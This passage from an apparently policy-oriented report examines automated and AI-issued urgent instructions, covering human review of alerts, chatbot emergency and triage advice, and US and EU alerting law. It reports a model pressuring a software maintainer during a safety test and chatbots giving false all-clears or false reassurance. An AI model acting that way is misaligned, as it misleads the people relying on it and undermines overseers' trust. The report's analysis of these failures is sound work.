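In the model, a reviewer who approves everything is worse than no reviewer, because the review delays alerts without stopping any false ones. Both s and f are then 1, and checking first is worth pL₁ − C. This is always less than the value of sending immediately, because L₁ is smaller than L₀. For the doubtful alert, checking first is worth −0.28, compared with −0.10 for sending immediately.

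A second reviewer helps only if they are independent and quick. Two reviewers who judge separately let through only 1 percent of false alerts, but they also let through fewer real ones, about 90 percent instead of 95. For the doubtful alert, adding the second reviewer raises the value of checking from 0.51 to 0.56 if it causes no delay. If the delay reduces the loss that can still be avoided from 8 to 7, the value falls to 0.48, which is lower than with one reviewer.

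These numbers are only illustrations, and s and f are hard to measure for rare events. The Kenwood investigation gives a rough upper limit for f. If reviewers passed on fewer than 1 percent of all alerts, and almost all alerts were false, they can't have approved much more than 1 percent of the false ones, which is about a tenth of the rate in the example. The share of real guns they recognise is unknown, but tests with staged images are one way to estimate it.

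The model also leaves out the effect of a false alert on later compliance, so it understates the value of checking, and it treats everyone as having the same amount of time to act. As with earthquakes, an issuer could alert the people nearest a wildfire at once and have someone check the message before sending it to people farther away.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs evidence that the system, or the first reviewer, didn't supply. In Hawaii this came from a phone call to Pacific Command, in Washington from a call to the tsunami warning centre, and at Lawton Chiles from a call to the school office. Someone who approves an evacuation order after reading only an AI's summary of the fire can't check whether the fire has crossed the road. They should at least see the camera image and the time it was taken, ideally before seeing what the system concluded.

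The person on duty also needs the authority to reject an alert, and enough protection to use it. If managers would fire a reviewer for rejecting one real alert but never ask about false ones the reviewer approved, it is sensible for that reviewer to approve everything. Officials who expect blame for false alarms have the opposite incentive. Agencies could review samples of both approved and rejected alerts, so that staff have reason to avoid both mistakes.

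Authority to approve an alert matters just as much. The dispatcher in Texas had to find a supervisor in the middle of the night, and in Valencia the former chiefs still dispute who could act. A rota should name one person who can approve alerts at each hour, and a backup in case that person doesn't answer.

If nobody answers the request for sign-off, the system must either hold the alert or send it anyway. The agency should choose this default for each instruction in advance, based on how dangerous the instruction is to obey and how soon it will be too late to act. A message telling people near a rising river to go upstairs could go out automatically after two minutes without a reply. An order to evacuate because of an earthquake predicted in three hours should wait while the system calls the next person.

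An organization may be able to split an instruction so that the safer part doesn't have to wait for sign-off. A school could lock its outside doors as soon as the software flags a gun, and call armed police only once a reviewer has seen the image. If the review takes one or two minutes, as it did at Kenwood, it would delay the police modestly in a real shooting and prevent nearly all the false calls.

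An automatic default can also change how reviewers behave. If staff know an alert will go out after two minutes anyway, some will wait rather than take responsibility for approving it. An agency that finds many of its alerts going out this way no longer has human sign-off in practice, and should either fix the staffing or acknowledge that its alerts are automated.

Finally, a cancellation has to reach everyone who received the alert. At Kenwood it arrived as another text message, which is easy to miss while enlarging a picture. It should have replaced the original alert on the screen, so that anyone who opened the link saw "cancelled" over the image. The inspector general recommended that all staff use the company's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees alerts in the same format, and that the district reconsider how many people receive them. If the principal had been alerted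 only after the reviewers decided, no cancellation would have been needed, but in a real shooting the principal would have learned of it a minute or two later.

Sirens are harder to take back, because residents can't tell from the sound that the last one was a mistake. Washington would have to follow a false siren with a phone alert to the same places, using text prepared in advance. Someone should check that message too, since a mistaken correction could bring people back down to the beach before a real wave. The check can be quick. In Hawaii, the agency had confirmed with Pacific Command by 8:10 that there was no missile, and it could have sent a correction to everyone's phones a minute later.

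## Language models and AI agents as sources of urgent instructions

A language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes new text each time. It can answer questions and give different advice to a family with a car and to a wheelchair user on the third floor. A siren makes one sound, and a fixed warning template has blanks only for the place and time, so an agency can approve its wording months ahead.

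A language model can address millions of people separately, which makes its mistakes harder to notice and correct. Hawaii's false missile alert was the same on every phone, so one tweet from a congresswoman could correct it for everyone who saw her tweet. If a chatbot gives a thousand people different wrong answers, no single correction will fit them all, and neighbours who compare their instructions may find that they conflict.

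How much this matters depends on whether the model drafts a warning for an official, advises someone who asks for help, or contacts people without being asked.

### Drafting warnings for officials

Officials often have only minutes to fit one warning into many formats. *Alert! Crafting evidence-based warning messages with Generative AI*, by Snair, Miller and Erwin, describes staff writing for a dozen platforms, including phone alerts of 90 and 360 characters, broadcast messages and social media. Their invented example of a bad alert, about an ammonia leak, tells everyone in the "ERZ" to start "SIP protocols". Few readers would recognise this as an order to stay indoors. A language model could rewrite it in plain words for every platform in seconds. But Snair and her co-authors appear to be promoting a tool they helped to build, and they give no test results.

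*CrisiText* (Gonella, Campedelli and colleagues, 2026) presents more than 100,000 warning messages written by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, for 13 kinds of emergency. The researchers took descriptions of nearly 18,000 emergencies from an archive of US public alerts and a database of terrorist attacks. The model turned each description into a sequence of events and wrote a warning for each event. Its instructions included Sutton and Kuligowski's guidance on wording and official US advice on what to do in each kind of emergency.

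Two experts in crisis communication checked 1,000 of the messages. Five (0.5 percent) gave wrong advice, and another 38 needed small edits, such as changing "loud explosion" to "explosion". At that rate, the full set would contain about 500 messages with wrong advice. The experts didn't check any human-written warnings, so their review doesn't show whether officials writing in a hurry make such mistakes more or less often.

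The researchers also had the model write deliberately poor versions. One advised people in western Washington, where weeks of rain had soaked the ground, to mop up the water around their homes with towels. Crowd-workers who compared messages preferred the proper versions at least 80 percent of the time, but deliberately poor messages are easy to beat. The crowd-workers judged tone and instructions, and didn't say what they would do if they received the message. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would understand and follow an AI-written warning as readily as one from an experienced official.

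The model's task was also easier than a duty officer's, because it started from a finished description of each emergency. Early reports of a real fire are incomplete and contradictory, and a model may fill the gaps with plausible details. Gonella and colleagues acknowledge that they did little analysis of factual accuracy.

One of their experiments suggests a way to reduce bad advice. They trained a smaller model on two kinds of emergency and tested it on a third. It could still describe the new danger, but it had trouble generating advice on what people should do. When the researchers supplied the official instructions, a second language model used as a judge rated the resulting messages better 63 to 74 percent of the time. An agency should therefore give the model its approved advice for each hazard instead of relying on what the model learned in training.

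Gonella and colleagues say that such models should assist experts, not replace them, so a person would still approve the text. That gets harder as the number of versions grows. Twelve platforms and five languages make 60 texts. At 20 seconds each, an official who could read all five languages would need 20 minutes to read them. It would be quicker to approve one short list of facts (the danger, place, time and action) and have separate software check every version against it. Fluent speakers could test the translations in advance on invented emergencies.

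Models can also check warnings that people write. The same researchers trained a model to repair the deliberately poor messages, and the judging model preferred the repaired versions' instructions in 85 percent of comparisons. Most US phone alerts still leave out information readers need, so a tool that flags a missing street name or deadline could help even agencies that want to write their own warnings.

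### A chatbot cancels a tsunami warning

On 29 July 2025, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia's Pacific coast led to tsunami warnings around the ocean. Hawaii's began at 2:43 p.m. Grok, the chatbot built into the social media site X, told users that the authorities had cancelled it at 3:23 p.m. and that "Hawaii is safe". But The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information* (2025) reports that the warning stayed in force until after 10:30 p.m. and that the waves didn't reach the islands until the evening. Four minutes after its false claim, Grok correctly told another user that evacuations were under way.

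People reported similar errors in the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. Google replied that its search updates quickly as new information appears. *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that* (Beaty, 2025) adds that AI-generated videos of enormous waves drew millions of views at the same time. Anyone looking online for confirmation could have found both a false all-clear and false evidence of a catastrophe.

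The tsunami did no major damage, and it isn't known whether anyone went back to the beach because of Grok's false all-clear. Such a message is still more dangerous than most wrong answers because it reaches people who are already looking for a reason to stop evacuating. Hours of calm before the first wave would also have seemed to confirm it. Checking online helped people during Hawaii's missile scare, but a chatbot that repeats or misreads other posts adds no independent evidence.

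### What happens when the model can't see the alerts

*False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (Fadurudeen, 2026) describes a small experiment that gives a likely explanation for some errors of this kind. Fadurudeen had built an assistant that gives advice on severe weather. In Tucson, Arizona, he noticed that a version without access to official alerts reported that there were none, although the US National Weather Service had issued two. He then recorded real alerts for several days in October and replayed them to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 under different conditions.

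| What the model received | Implied that all was calm during a real alert | Raised some alarm when there was no alert |
|---|---|---|
| The alerts and the assistant's full instructions | 0 of 66 | 0 of 32 |
| The alerts and minimal instructions | 0 of 69 | 28 of 32 |
| No alerts | 26 of 69 | 31 of 32 |
| No alerts, and an instruction to admit this | 31 of 69 | 32 of 32 |

When the model couldn't see the alerts, it gave false reassurance in more than a third of cases. Telling it to disclose this limitation didn't help. Only 12 of the 69 answers did so, and false reassurance rose slightly, though the rise could be due to chance. A line at the bottom of the screen saying that a chatbot "may not have current information" seems unlikely to do better.

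With the alerts, false reassurance disappeared, but the model with minimal instructions raised an alarm on most quiet days. It rated the danger as only "minor" in 27 of those 28 cases, which makes the result less serious. Adding one sentence on how to respond when there are no alerts cut the number of alarms from 28 to 10. Developers therefore need to test the assistant on ordinary days as well as during storms, or it may give people dozens of false alarms before the first real one.

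Fadurudeen also found two faults that had little to do with the model. His software didn't separate real alerts from the Weather Service's test messages, and an early version of his data contained ten tsunami warnings that were all tests. The full assistant failed to answer in three alert cases, probably because the answers exceeded a length limit. Complicated emergencies need longer answers, so a limit like this is most likely to cut off help when several dangers occur at once.

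This is a pilot study with one model. Fadurudeen judged the answers himself and changed the categories after a first pass, which lowered the full assistant's rate of false reassurance from 9 percent to zero. His computer was asleep for 77 percent of the recording period, so he probably missed many short warnings. The data also contain essentially no tornadoes, hurricanes or wildfires. But the gap between none and 26 out of 69 is large, and the result is unsurprising because a model can't report an alert it never received.

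Tests on wildfire questions support the same conclusion. *AI4Fire* (2026) reports that six leading models answered at most 16 percent of database questions correctly on their own, and at least 88.5 percent when they could search the database. Fire agencies have begun using chatbots to answer the public. For these chatbots, what they can look up and how recently they looked it up probably matter more than which company made the model.

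### Advice in a medical emergency

In medicine, however, there is often no official alert for a chatbot to look up, so it has to work out how urgent a person's symptoms are from their description.

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives health advice to the public. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions, in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies, it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to hospital immediately. In some of the asthma cases, its response identified a sign of failing breathing but then gave reasons to discount it.

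That 52 percent figure comes from only four written cases, two about asthma and two about a dangerous complication of diabetes, and 28 of the 33 errors were about asthma. The service made no such errors in 128 responses about strokes, severe allergic reactions and two other textbook emergencies. It seems to have had trouble with conditions that are still getting worse, which is when urgent advice can do the most good.

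The test also required the service to choose one of four letters and did not allow it to ask questions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six other models on the same four emergencies. The models' advice was not urgent enough 17 percent of the time in the original format and 50 percent of the time when they could answer in their own words. The format had the opposite effect in a separate asthma case, where one model never chose the emergency option in 25 attempts with letters but recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text attempts.

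The 50 percent figure partly reflects how the answers were scored. All of those answers advised same-day care, which the scale grouped with waiting a day or two. Across the full set of cases, many answers also told the patient to go to hospital if some further sign appeared. A cautious nurse might give similar advice by phone, and a chatbot in normal use could ask about the sign directly. But the patient then has to keep checking for it, which someone who is short of breath and alone may not be able to do.

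Other tests found fewer missed emergencies. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, reported 23 misses in 415 responses, or 5.5 percent. Of the chatbots' errors, 97 percent made a case seem more urgent than it was. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* included only five emergencies, too few to rank the systems. ChatGPT and Gemini sent all five to hospital, while the British health service's online symptom checker missed one and offered a call with a nurse instead.

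A chatbot's stated confidence does little to help people spot emergencies it has missed or decide whether to get a second opinion. The chatbots in the psychiatric study expressed high confidence in 96 percent of their ratings, including all 23 missed emergencies.

These studies mostly measure the advice, not what people do with it. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review of earlier research, includes limited evidence on compliance. In one study, a tool sent only about ten people for more urgent care than they needed, and 60 percent of them intended to follow the advice. In another, 53 percent of patients whom a tool classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department in the next 48 hours. Some may have gone elsewhere or recovered, but evidently people don't always comply with urgent instructions from a medical tool.

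Real conversations are also messier than written cases. Ramaswamy and colleagues point to controlled studies in which people left out symptoms and misapplied correct advice. In borderline cases, the system's advice changed 13 percent of the time when relatives or friends played down the symptoms, compared with 3 percent without such remarks. A frightened patient whose partner says "it's just a cold" may therefore get the same reassurance from the system.

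Chatbots may be better at planning than at giving immediate orders. In *RESPONSE* (2025), people compared a model's answers about crises with answers written by humans. For immediate action, they preferred the human answers 57 percent of the time and the model's 37 percent, but for help over the following month they preferred the model's 64 percent of the time. Models have improved a lot since then, so the immediate gap may have closed. It would still make sense to check that a new assistant is reliable on questions like how to claim insurance or where to find clean water before using it to give immediate instructions.

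### How often models guess

When a model doesn't have the answer to a question, it can decline to answer or make one up. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), from the research firm Artificial Analysis, measures this with difficult factual questions. It defines a model's "hallucination rate" as wrong answers divided by all the questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined. The rate was 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon. The firm put it at 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in late October and 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November, both at their highest effort settings.

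A rate of 50 percent doesn't mean that half of a model's answers are wrong. The firm also publishes a net score, which adds points for correct answers and subtracts points for wrong ones. If that score is simply the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, readers can work out the rest from the two published figures.

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Net score | 54 | 48 |
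| Hallucination rate | 11% | 50% |
| Questions answered correctly | about 59% | about 65% |
| Questions answered wrongly | about 5% | about 17% |
| Chance that an answer is wrong, if the model gives one | about 7% | about 21% |

The last row leaves out partly correct answers. By this estimate, Claude Opus 5.5 answers more questions correctly, but a person who receives an answer from it is about three times as likely to be misled.

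The model that gets more questions right may be the better choice for a student writing an essay, who can check its answers, but a driver deciding whether to go through smoke can't check them. If a chatbot says it doesn't know whether the road is open, the driver loses a few seconds and can call the fire department or choose another road. A driver who gets a confident wrong answer has no reason to keep looking. Emergency services should therefore prefer a model that guesses less, even if it answers fewer questions.

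The firm chose hard questions across subjects such as law and software, so these rates don't predict how often a model would be wrong about a flood. Access to live data would also remove many of the gaps that lead to guessing. But when Fadurudeen's model had no alerts, it faced a similar gap, and it often described a calm day instead of saying that it didn't know.

### Contacting a parent or the police

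A system that contacts people unprompted has to infer that someone is in danger, often from a conversation alone. This inference can be unreliable. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health on 14 written cases of people with suicidal thoughts, and it showed a banner with a crisis line in only four. For one man who had thought about taking pills, the banner appeared in all 16 versions of the case that gave only his symptoms and in none of the 16 that added normal blood results, even though blood tests can't show that a person is safe from suicide.

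When a detector fails to trigger a banner, the user isn't shown a phone number. Misses would be worse if the same kind of detector decided when to call a parent, because parents who know about the feature may take the absence of a call as a sign that their child is well. Parents could rely on the detector more than on a smoke alarm, because they can't test it.

False alerts do harm too. A teenager whose parents receive one may stop confiding in anyone, and a mistaken call to the police could bring armed officers, as a false AI gun detection did at Kenwood High School. Few conversations involve immediate danger, so most alerts would be false unless someone filtered them.

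When OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, it had a small team of trained human reviewers check cases in which its software detected possible self-harm by a teenager whose account was linked to a parent's. If the reviewers saw signs of acute distress, the company would alert the parent by email, text message and phone notification. The company accepted that some of these alerts would be false. A month earlier, it had said that its reviewers might refer imminent threats against other people to the police, but that it was not referring cases of self-harm to them, out of respect for users' privacy.

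The reviewers can read the conversation, which helps them recognise a song lyric or a school essay, but they can't see whether the teenager is at home or has already taken something. A parent can often find out by knocking on the bedroom door. Notifying a parent by mistake is therefore fairly safe, as long as the message is a request to check on the child and not an announcement that the child is about to die. Police officers know less about the family and can do more harm, so calling them should require much stronger evidence.

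Parents are the wrong people to contact if they are the ones endangering the child. Notifying them could leave the child worse off, and software may miss the danger when the child only hints at violence at home. Letting users choose a trusted contact in advance would help adults and older teenagers, though that person may be asleep or no longer a friend. Any such scheme needs a second contact to try if the first doesn't respond within a set time.

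The message also has to be believable. Parents may mistake a text saying their daughter is in danger for a scam like the ones that use cloned voices. They would more readily trust a notification inside an app they had set up themselves.

AI agents are models that can use tools such as email and web browsers, so they could contact people without any feature designed for that purpose. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute described how a model had pressured a software maintainer during a test. A rule that covers only official emergency notifications won't stop an agent with an email account from emailing people, so developers need to restrict whom an agent can contact.

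### Persuasion and commands

Language models can be very persuasive. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford found that AI systems changed people's minds more than champion debaters did. The systems were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

Donating is a behavior, so the donation result is stronger evidence than a survey of opinions. But debates and fundraising don't put anyone in immediate danger, so the study doesn't show that people would obey a model that told them to leave a building within ten seconds. Such a short command contains hardly any argument, and everyone in the main Georgia Tech experiment followed the robot without one.

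The findings matter more when people have several minutes and are reluctant to move. A man who refuses to leave his house in a wildfire might give in to a system that keeps answering his objections. This would save his life if the fire is coming, but otherwise it would put him on a dangerous road for nothing. A language model can produce persuasive false reasons for any situation, like the simulated robot's claim to know the closest exit. An emergency assistant should therefore draw its reasons from verified facts, and designers shouldn't reward it just for getting more people to comply.

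### Answering the questions that delay people

Language models could be most useful after an official warning. A phone alert can't answer the questions that lead to milling, in which people seek more information before acting, and emergency lines can't take a call from everyone who receives the alert. A chatbot with the official map and a person's location could tell them in one reply whether the alert applied to them, which confused residents during Boulder's flood.

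Translation could help people whom warnings don't reach now, like the Spanish speakers in Saragosa. *Multilingual Agent System for Inclusive Wildfire Evacuation Guidance* (2026) describes an early system that gives people with limited English a danger level, advice and a route out. It uses data from the US government and the fire-tracking app Watch Duty, and repeats its assessment as conditions change. Its developers report a successful trial, but the trial was qualitative and produced no figures on whether people left sooner or took safer roads.

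An agency should ask for such figures. *A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience* (2026) argues for judging warnings by the protective action that follows, instead of by how many people they reach. Researchers could run evacuations like those at the Newcastle station, give half the passengers an assistant on their phones and measure how soon each group starts to move. They should also include false and outdated instructions, to see whether the assistant helps people notice the mistake or talks them out of their doubts.

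Chatbots may have mixed results in emergencies. Reading and typing take too long for a chatbot to help in the seconds before an earthquake. It may also fail when a whole city uses it at once, as the link in Los Angeles County's false alert did for many people. Most of the emergency products in the RAND survey need a constant connection. If a chatbot tailors routes by sending every household down the fastest road, traffic will soon make that road slower than the alternatives, and a person is unlikely to notice this from a single conversation.

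An agency could keep many of the benefits of a language model without letting it change the instruction. Everyone in the danger zone would get the same approved wording, and the model would only explain it, translate it and answer questions. It could not cancel or weaken the order. Each answer would show the official warning's current status and when the system last checked it. If the connection failed, the screen would return to the original alert.

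## What the law requires of those who issue urgent instructions

A county that lets a language model explain its evacuation order is still the issuer of that order. The law covers much less when a system issues its own instructions. US rules mainly control who can use the official alert channels, and the EU's AI Act regulates particular uses of AI, so a system that warns the public directly can fall outside both.

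### Who may send a public alert in the United States

The President and thousands of federal, state, tribal, territorial and local bodies may send alerts through the national system, according to the FCC's *Modernization of the Nation’s Alerting Systems* (2026). More than 2,000 of these bodies use FEMA's gateway, IPAWS. A county that wants to join signs an agreement with FEMA and applies for its permissions. Its staff take a short online course and must then send a practice alert in FEMA's test system every month. The monthly exercise shows that they can operate the software, but it doesn't show that they would decide well about an evacuation.

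FEMA deals with the issuers, while the FCC regulates the companies that deliver the alerts.

| Party | Main duties under these rules |
|---|---|
| Public agencies that send alerts | Meet FEMA's conditions for access |
| Radio, television and cable companies | Relay national alerts, secure their equipment, report false alerts |
| Phone companies that take part | Deliver alerts to the right area, support the blocking of duplicates |
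| Companies that sell alerting software to agencies | None directly |
| Private apps, chatbots and robots | None, unless they use the official codes or tones |

One FCC rule bars everyone from transmitting the emergency codes or the Attention Signal, or an imitation of them, except in a real emergency, an authorised test or a few other listed cases, according to the text of the rule on CustomsMobile. The broadcaster ABC paid $395,000 in 2019 over a comedy sketch that used an imitation of the phone alert tone. But these rules cover only sounds and codes, so a company whose chatbot wrongly told a million people to evacuate would not break them if no tone played. Laws against hoaxes usually apply only to people who know that their message is false, so they wouldn't cover an accidental software error.

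Broadcasters and cable companies must also email the FCC within 24 hours of discovering that they have sent a false alert. The duty doesn't extend to the agency that wrote the alert or the company whose software garbled it. After the false Los Angeles alert, Robert Garcia and thirteen other members of Congress had to write to the county, Genasys, FEMA and the FCC to find out what happened.

Congressman Robert Garcia's office also found that FEMA had not finished its certification programmes for alert senders and software vendors, five years after Congress called for improvements. The office urged FEMA to finish them and the FCC to set measurable standards for how reliable, accurate and fast phone alerts must be. Certification might have prevented the Los Angeles error, but only if FEMA had tested what the software did when the outline of the target area was missing.

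### The FCC's review

In August 2025 the FCC began a ground-up review of the alert systems. A law firm's note, *FCC Considers Significant Overhaul of Nation's Alert and Warning Systems* (2025), suggested that the review could affect "many previously unregulated parties".

The results so far are more modest. In June 2026 the FCC decided that the systems generally worked, kept the older broadcast network as a backup and adopted the security rules for broadcasters. It dropped an earlier plan for wider cybersecurity duties, partly because broadcasters feared they would be liable whenever someone hacked them.

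The FCC also proposed further changes, and the period for replies ended on 29 September 2026. According to the FCC's *Wireless Emergency Alerts; the Emergency Alert System* (2026), these would include:

- Stations would have to reject alerts that carry no digital signature. At present they may still broadcast an internet-delivered alert that has none.
- Every phone alert would carry one identifier on all networks. One phone company uses different numbers on each generation of its network, which the FCC thinks may explain some of the repeated alerts in Los Angeles.

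Another proposal would let stations replace their dedicated alert equipment with software. Broadcasters' associations in 49 states support this as long as it is voluntary (Langan, 2026, *State Broadcasters Want the FCC to Ease Into Software-Based EAS*).

None of these changes concerns software that issues alerts without human approval. USGS told the FCC that the FCC's goals focused on what the systems can do, not on whether they make the public safer. The FCC replied that its existing goals covered such concerns. An agency could therefore meet every delivery standard even if most of its alerts were false.

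### What the EU counts as high-risk

The AI Act puts its strictest duties, short of a ban, on systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI that evaluates or classifies emergency calls, dispatches emergency services or decides who gets help first, and AI that triages emergency patients. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give examples.

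| System | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
| Ranks emergency calls by urgency | Yes |
| Listens to a call and flags signs of a life-threatening emergency for the call-taker | Yes |
| Transcribes a call and picks out keywords | No |
| Predicts a wildfire's path and sends crews, or clearly recommends where staff should go | Yes |
| Only predicts a wildfire's path | No |
| Prepares weather data for a commander who decides where to place crews | Exempt, because the task is preparatory |

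The second and third rows describe similar cases. Keywords such as "not breathing" will influence a call-taker even if the software attaches no rating to them, so a vendor could avoid the high-risk duties by removing the rating, and still keep much of its effect.

### What Article 14 demands

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

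The law requires human oversight that suits the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting, but it doesn't require a person to approve each output. A dispatch system that acts on its own while a supervisor watches might therefore comply.

The Act sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The rule doesn't apply to police, migration, border or asylum work where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. It also doesn't cover evacuation orders, so a false one can be issued without a second person checking it.

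These duties are not yet in force. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. This group includes systems for emergency calls. The duties start on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt until someone significantly changes their design, although the Act sets a separate deadline for older systems that public authorities use.

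Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names. They doubt that the awareness duty will achieve much, because it falls on the company that supplies the system, while the bias occurs in the organisation that uses it and depends partly on how that organisation works. The duty is also hard to enforce, because showing that a reviewer relied too much on a system often requires knowing what the right decision was. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) also warns that traditional compliance tests can't easily deal with such duties.

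The flight-simulation experiments partly support these doubts, because warning people about the bias reduced only their errors of commission. A dispatcher who knows about the bias may therefore reject more bad alerts but be no more likely to notice when an alert is missing.

### Whether the Act covers an AI that warns the public

An AI that tells residents to flee a wildfire probably isn't high-risk under the Commission's draft guidelines. Systems that detect or forecast disasters count as high-risk only if their purpose is to decide when or where to send emergency services. The Commission suggests that these services may include organisations that carry out evacuations. If so, software that sends crews to evacuate a village would be high-risk, but software that tells the villagers to drive out themselves would not, even though a mistake by either could kill them.

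The Act also covers AI that serves as a safety component in critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page lists a fire alarm controller in a cloud computing centre and a system that links water levels to road traffic during floods, but not public warning. Software that closes a flooded road could well count as a safety component, but it is less clear whether software that texts drivers to avoid the road would. A warning system could also be covered as part of a regulated product, as some medical chatbots might be.

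The Commission says in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) that the examples are not exhaustive, so it could still add public warning. It would have good reason to, because an AI that orders evacuations affects everybody in the area, whereas one that ranks calls affects the people who ring for help.

### Who answers for the harm

Suppose an automated system directs a family onto a road that a fire has already reached, or fails while they are asleep. The family might blame the agency, the software vendor or the official on duty, and each of them might blame the family.

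In *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955), the US Supreme Court held that the government could be liable after a barge ran aground near a lighthouse whose light had gone out. The Coast Guard had no duty to run a lighthouse, but once it did and sailors relied on the light, it had to take reasonable care to keep it working or warn them that it was out. The same reasoning would suit an AI warning system that loses its connection without alerting anyone.

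Courts have given agencies more protection when the failure involves official judgement. In *Brown v. United States* (1986), fishermen had died in a storm that government forecasters did not predict, and one of the government's weather buoys was faulty. A federal appeals court rejected the claims over their deaths because it treated the forecasting service as a matter of official discretion, for which people generally can't sue the federal government. An agency's choice of alert threshold would probably get similar protection. State and local agencies have their own immunity rules, so a family's chance of winning a claim against one depends partly on where it lives.

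Under the WARN Act, the 2006 law behind US phone alerts, users can't sue a participating phone company for harm from an alert, or from a failure to transmit one, if the company met its obligations under the law.

Software vendors have no such general protection from liability, but someone who suffers harm usually has no contract with the vendor, and US courts have not settled when software counts as a product. The EU's new product liability rules count software as a product and apply to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Under these rules, an injured person will have to prove that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless.

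Individual staff can face prosecution. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four employees of Skyguide, the air traffic control company, over the Überlingen collision. The investigation of the Valencia floods has likewise focused on the two people who ran the region's emergency response.

People who ignore a correct order usually bear the loss themselves, and some US states make it an offence to refuse a mandatory evacuation, though officials rarely enforce this. Responsibility is harder to settle when an alert is late or missing, because a family that sues would usually have to show that a timely alert would more likely than not have saved them. Many people in the Palisades stayed despite evacuation orders, so the issuer's lawyers could argue that the family might have done the same.

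### How fear of blame moves the threshold

Blame can push an issuer towards too many alerts or too few. Suppose an official suffers a penalty F for a false alert and M for a missed one, whether in court, at work or in the newspapers. If the chance of real danger is p, the average penalty is (1 − p)F for sending the alert and pM for holding it back. An official who cared only about blame would therefore send it when

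p > F / (F + M)

Suppose also that evacuating is worthwhile, under the cost–loss rule, whenever the danger is more than 10 percent likely.

| Penalty for a miss, compared with a false alert | Official sends the alert above | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | Too few alerts |
| 9 times as large | 10% | About right |
| 99 times as large | 1% | Too many alerts |

Prosecutions after a disaster push officials towards the bottom row, and dismissals after a false alarm push them towards the top. Most officials care about more than blame, but an agency could still review how it has treated past mistakes and consider which row its staff think they are in.

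Full immunity would remove both pressures, but it would also remove one of the reasons to repair a faulty system. The WARN Act's approach, which protects only companies that meet their obligations, seems better. Extending it to AI vendors would first require someone to define their obligations.

### The disagreement over mandatory approval

Some people want a person to approve every urgent directive. A person can ring the school or the tsunami centre, notice something the designers never considered, and be made to explain the decision afterwards. Baltimore County's reviewers filtered out nearly all the gun alerts they saw, which is good evidence for this view. Its main weakness is that human approval takes time. Laux and Ruschemeier quote a European Parliament opinion accepting that keeping a human in the loop "is not feasible in all cases", and earthquake alerts are an obvious example.

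Others would license automatic alerts one hazard at a time, based on measured performance. A licence could cap the false alarm ratio, require the issuer to publish its misses, and lapse after a serious failure. US regulators already make some exceptions for particular hazards. For example, the FCC has let phone companies skip precise targeting for USGS earthquake alerts, but this exception covers how the alerts are delivered and sets no standard for how often they must be right.

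Licensing is difficult because the most important events are the rarest. Google's earthquake system could have built up an excellent record on moderate earthquakes before it badly underestimated the one in Turkey in 2023. A software update can also make an old record meaningless. A regulator would have to test the system in simulated disasters as well as review its record, and limit the licence to the conditions tested.

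Ben Green objects to relying on human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do the job these policies give them, and that the policies make faulty systems look acceptable while shifting blame to front-line staff. He would instead require an agency to show, before adopting an algorithm, that using it is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works, and to submit this evidence to public review.

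*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* adds that more accurate systems are harder to supervise. It goes too far in claiming that Article 14 doesn't acknowledge such problems, since that provision mentions automation bias. Specialists quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* take the milder view that oversight can help if the overseer has enough training and authority, but can't solve every problem.

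Under Green's approach, an agency that can't show that its reviewers catch mistakes would have to change or abandon the system, not just remove the reviewers and let machines send alerts alone. Green and the supporters of licensing both want evidence before anyone uses a system, but Green would also ask whether the agency should be using an algorithm at all.

His approach would be slow, and people would depend on existing procedures in the meantime. In Kerr County, that meant waiting for a supervisor while the river rose. An agency should therefore have to produce the same evidence for its current procedure, including how long approval takes at night and how many mistakes it catches.
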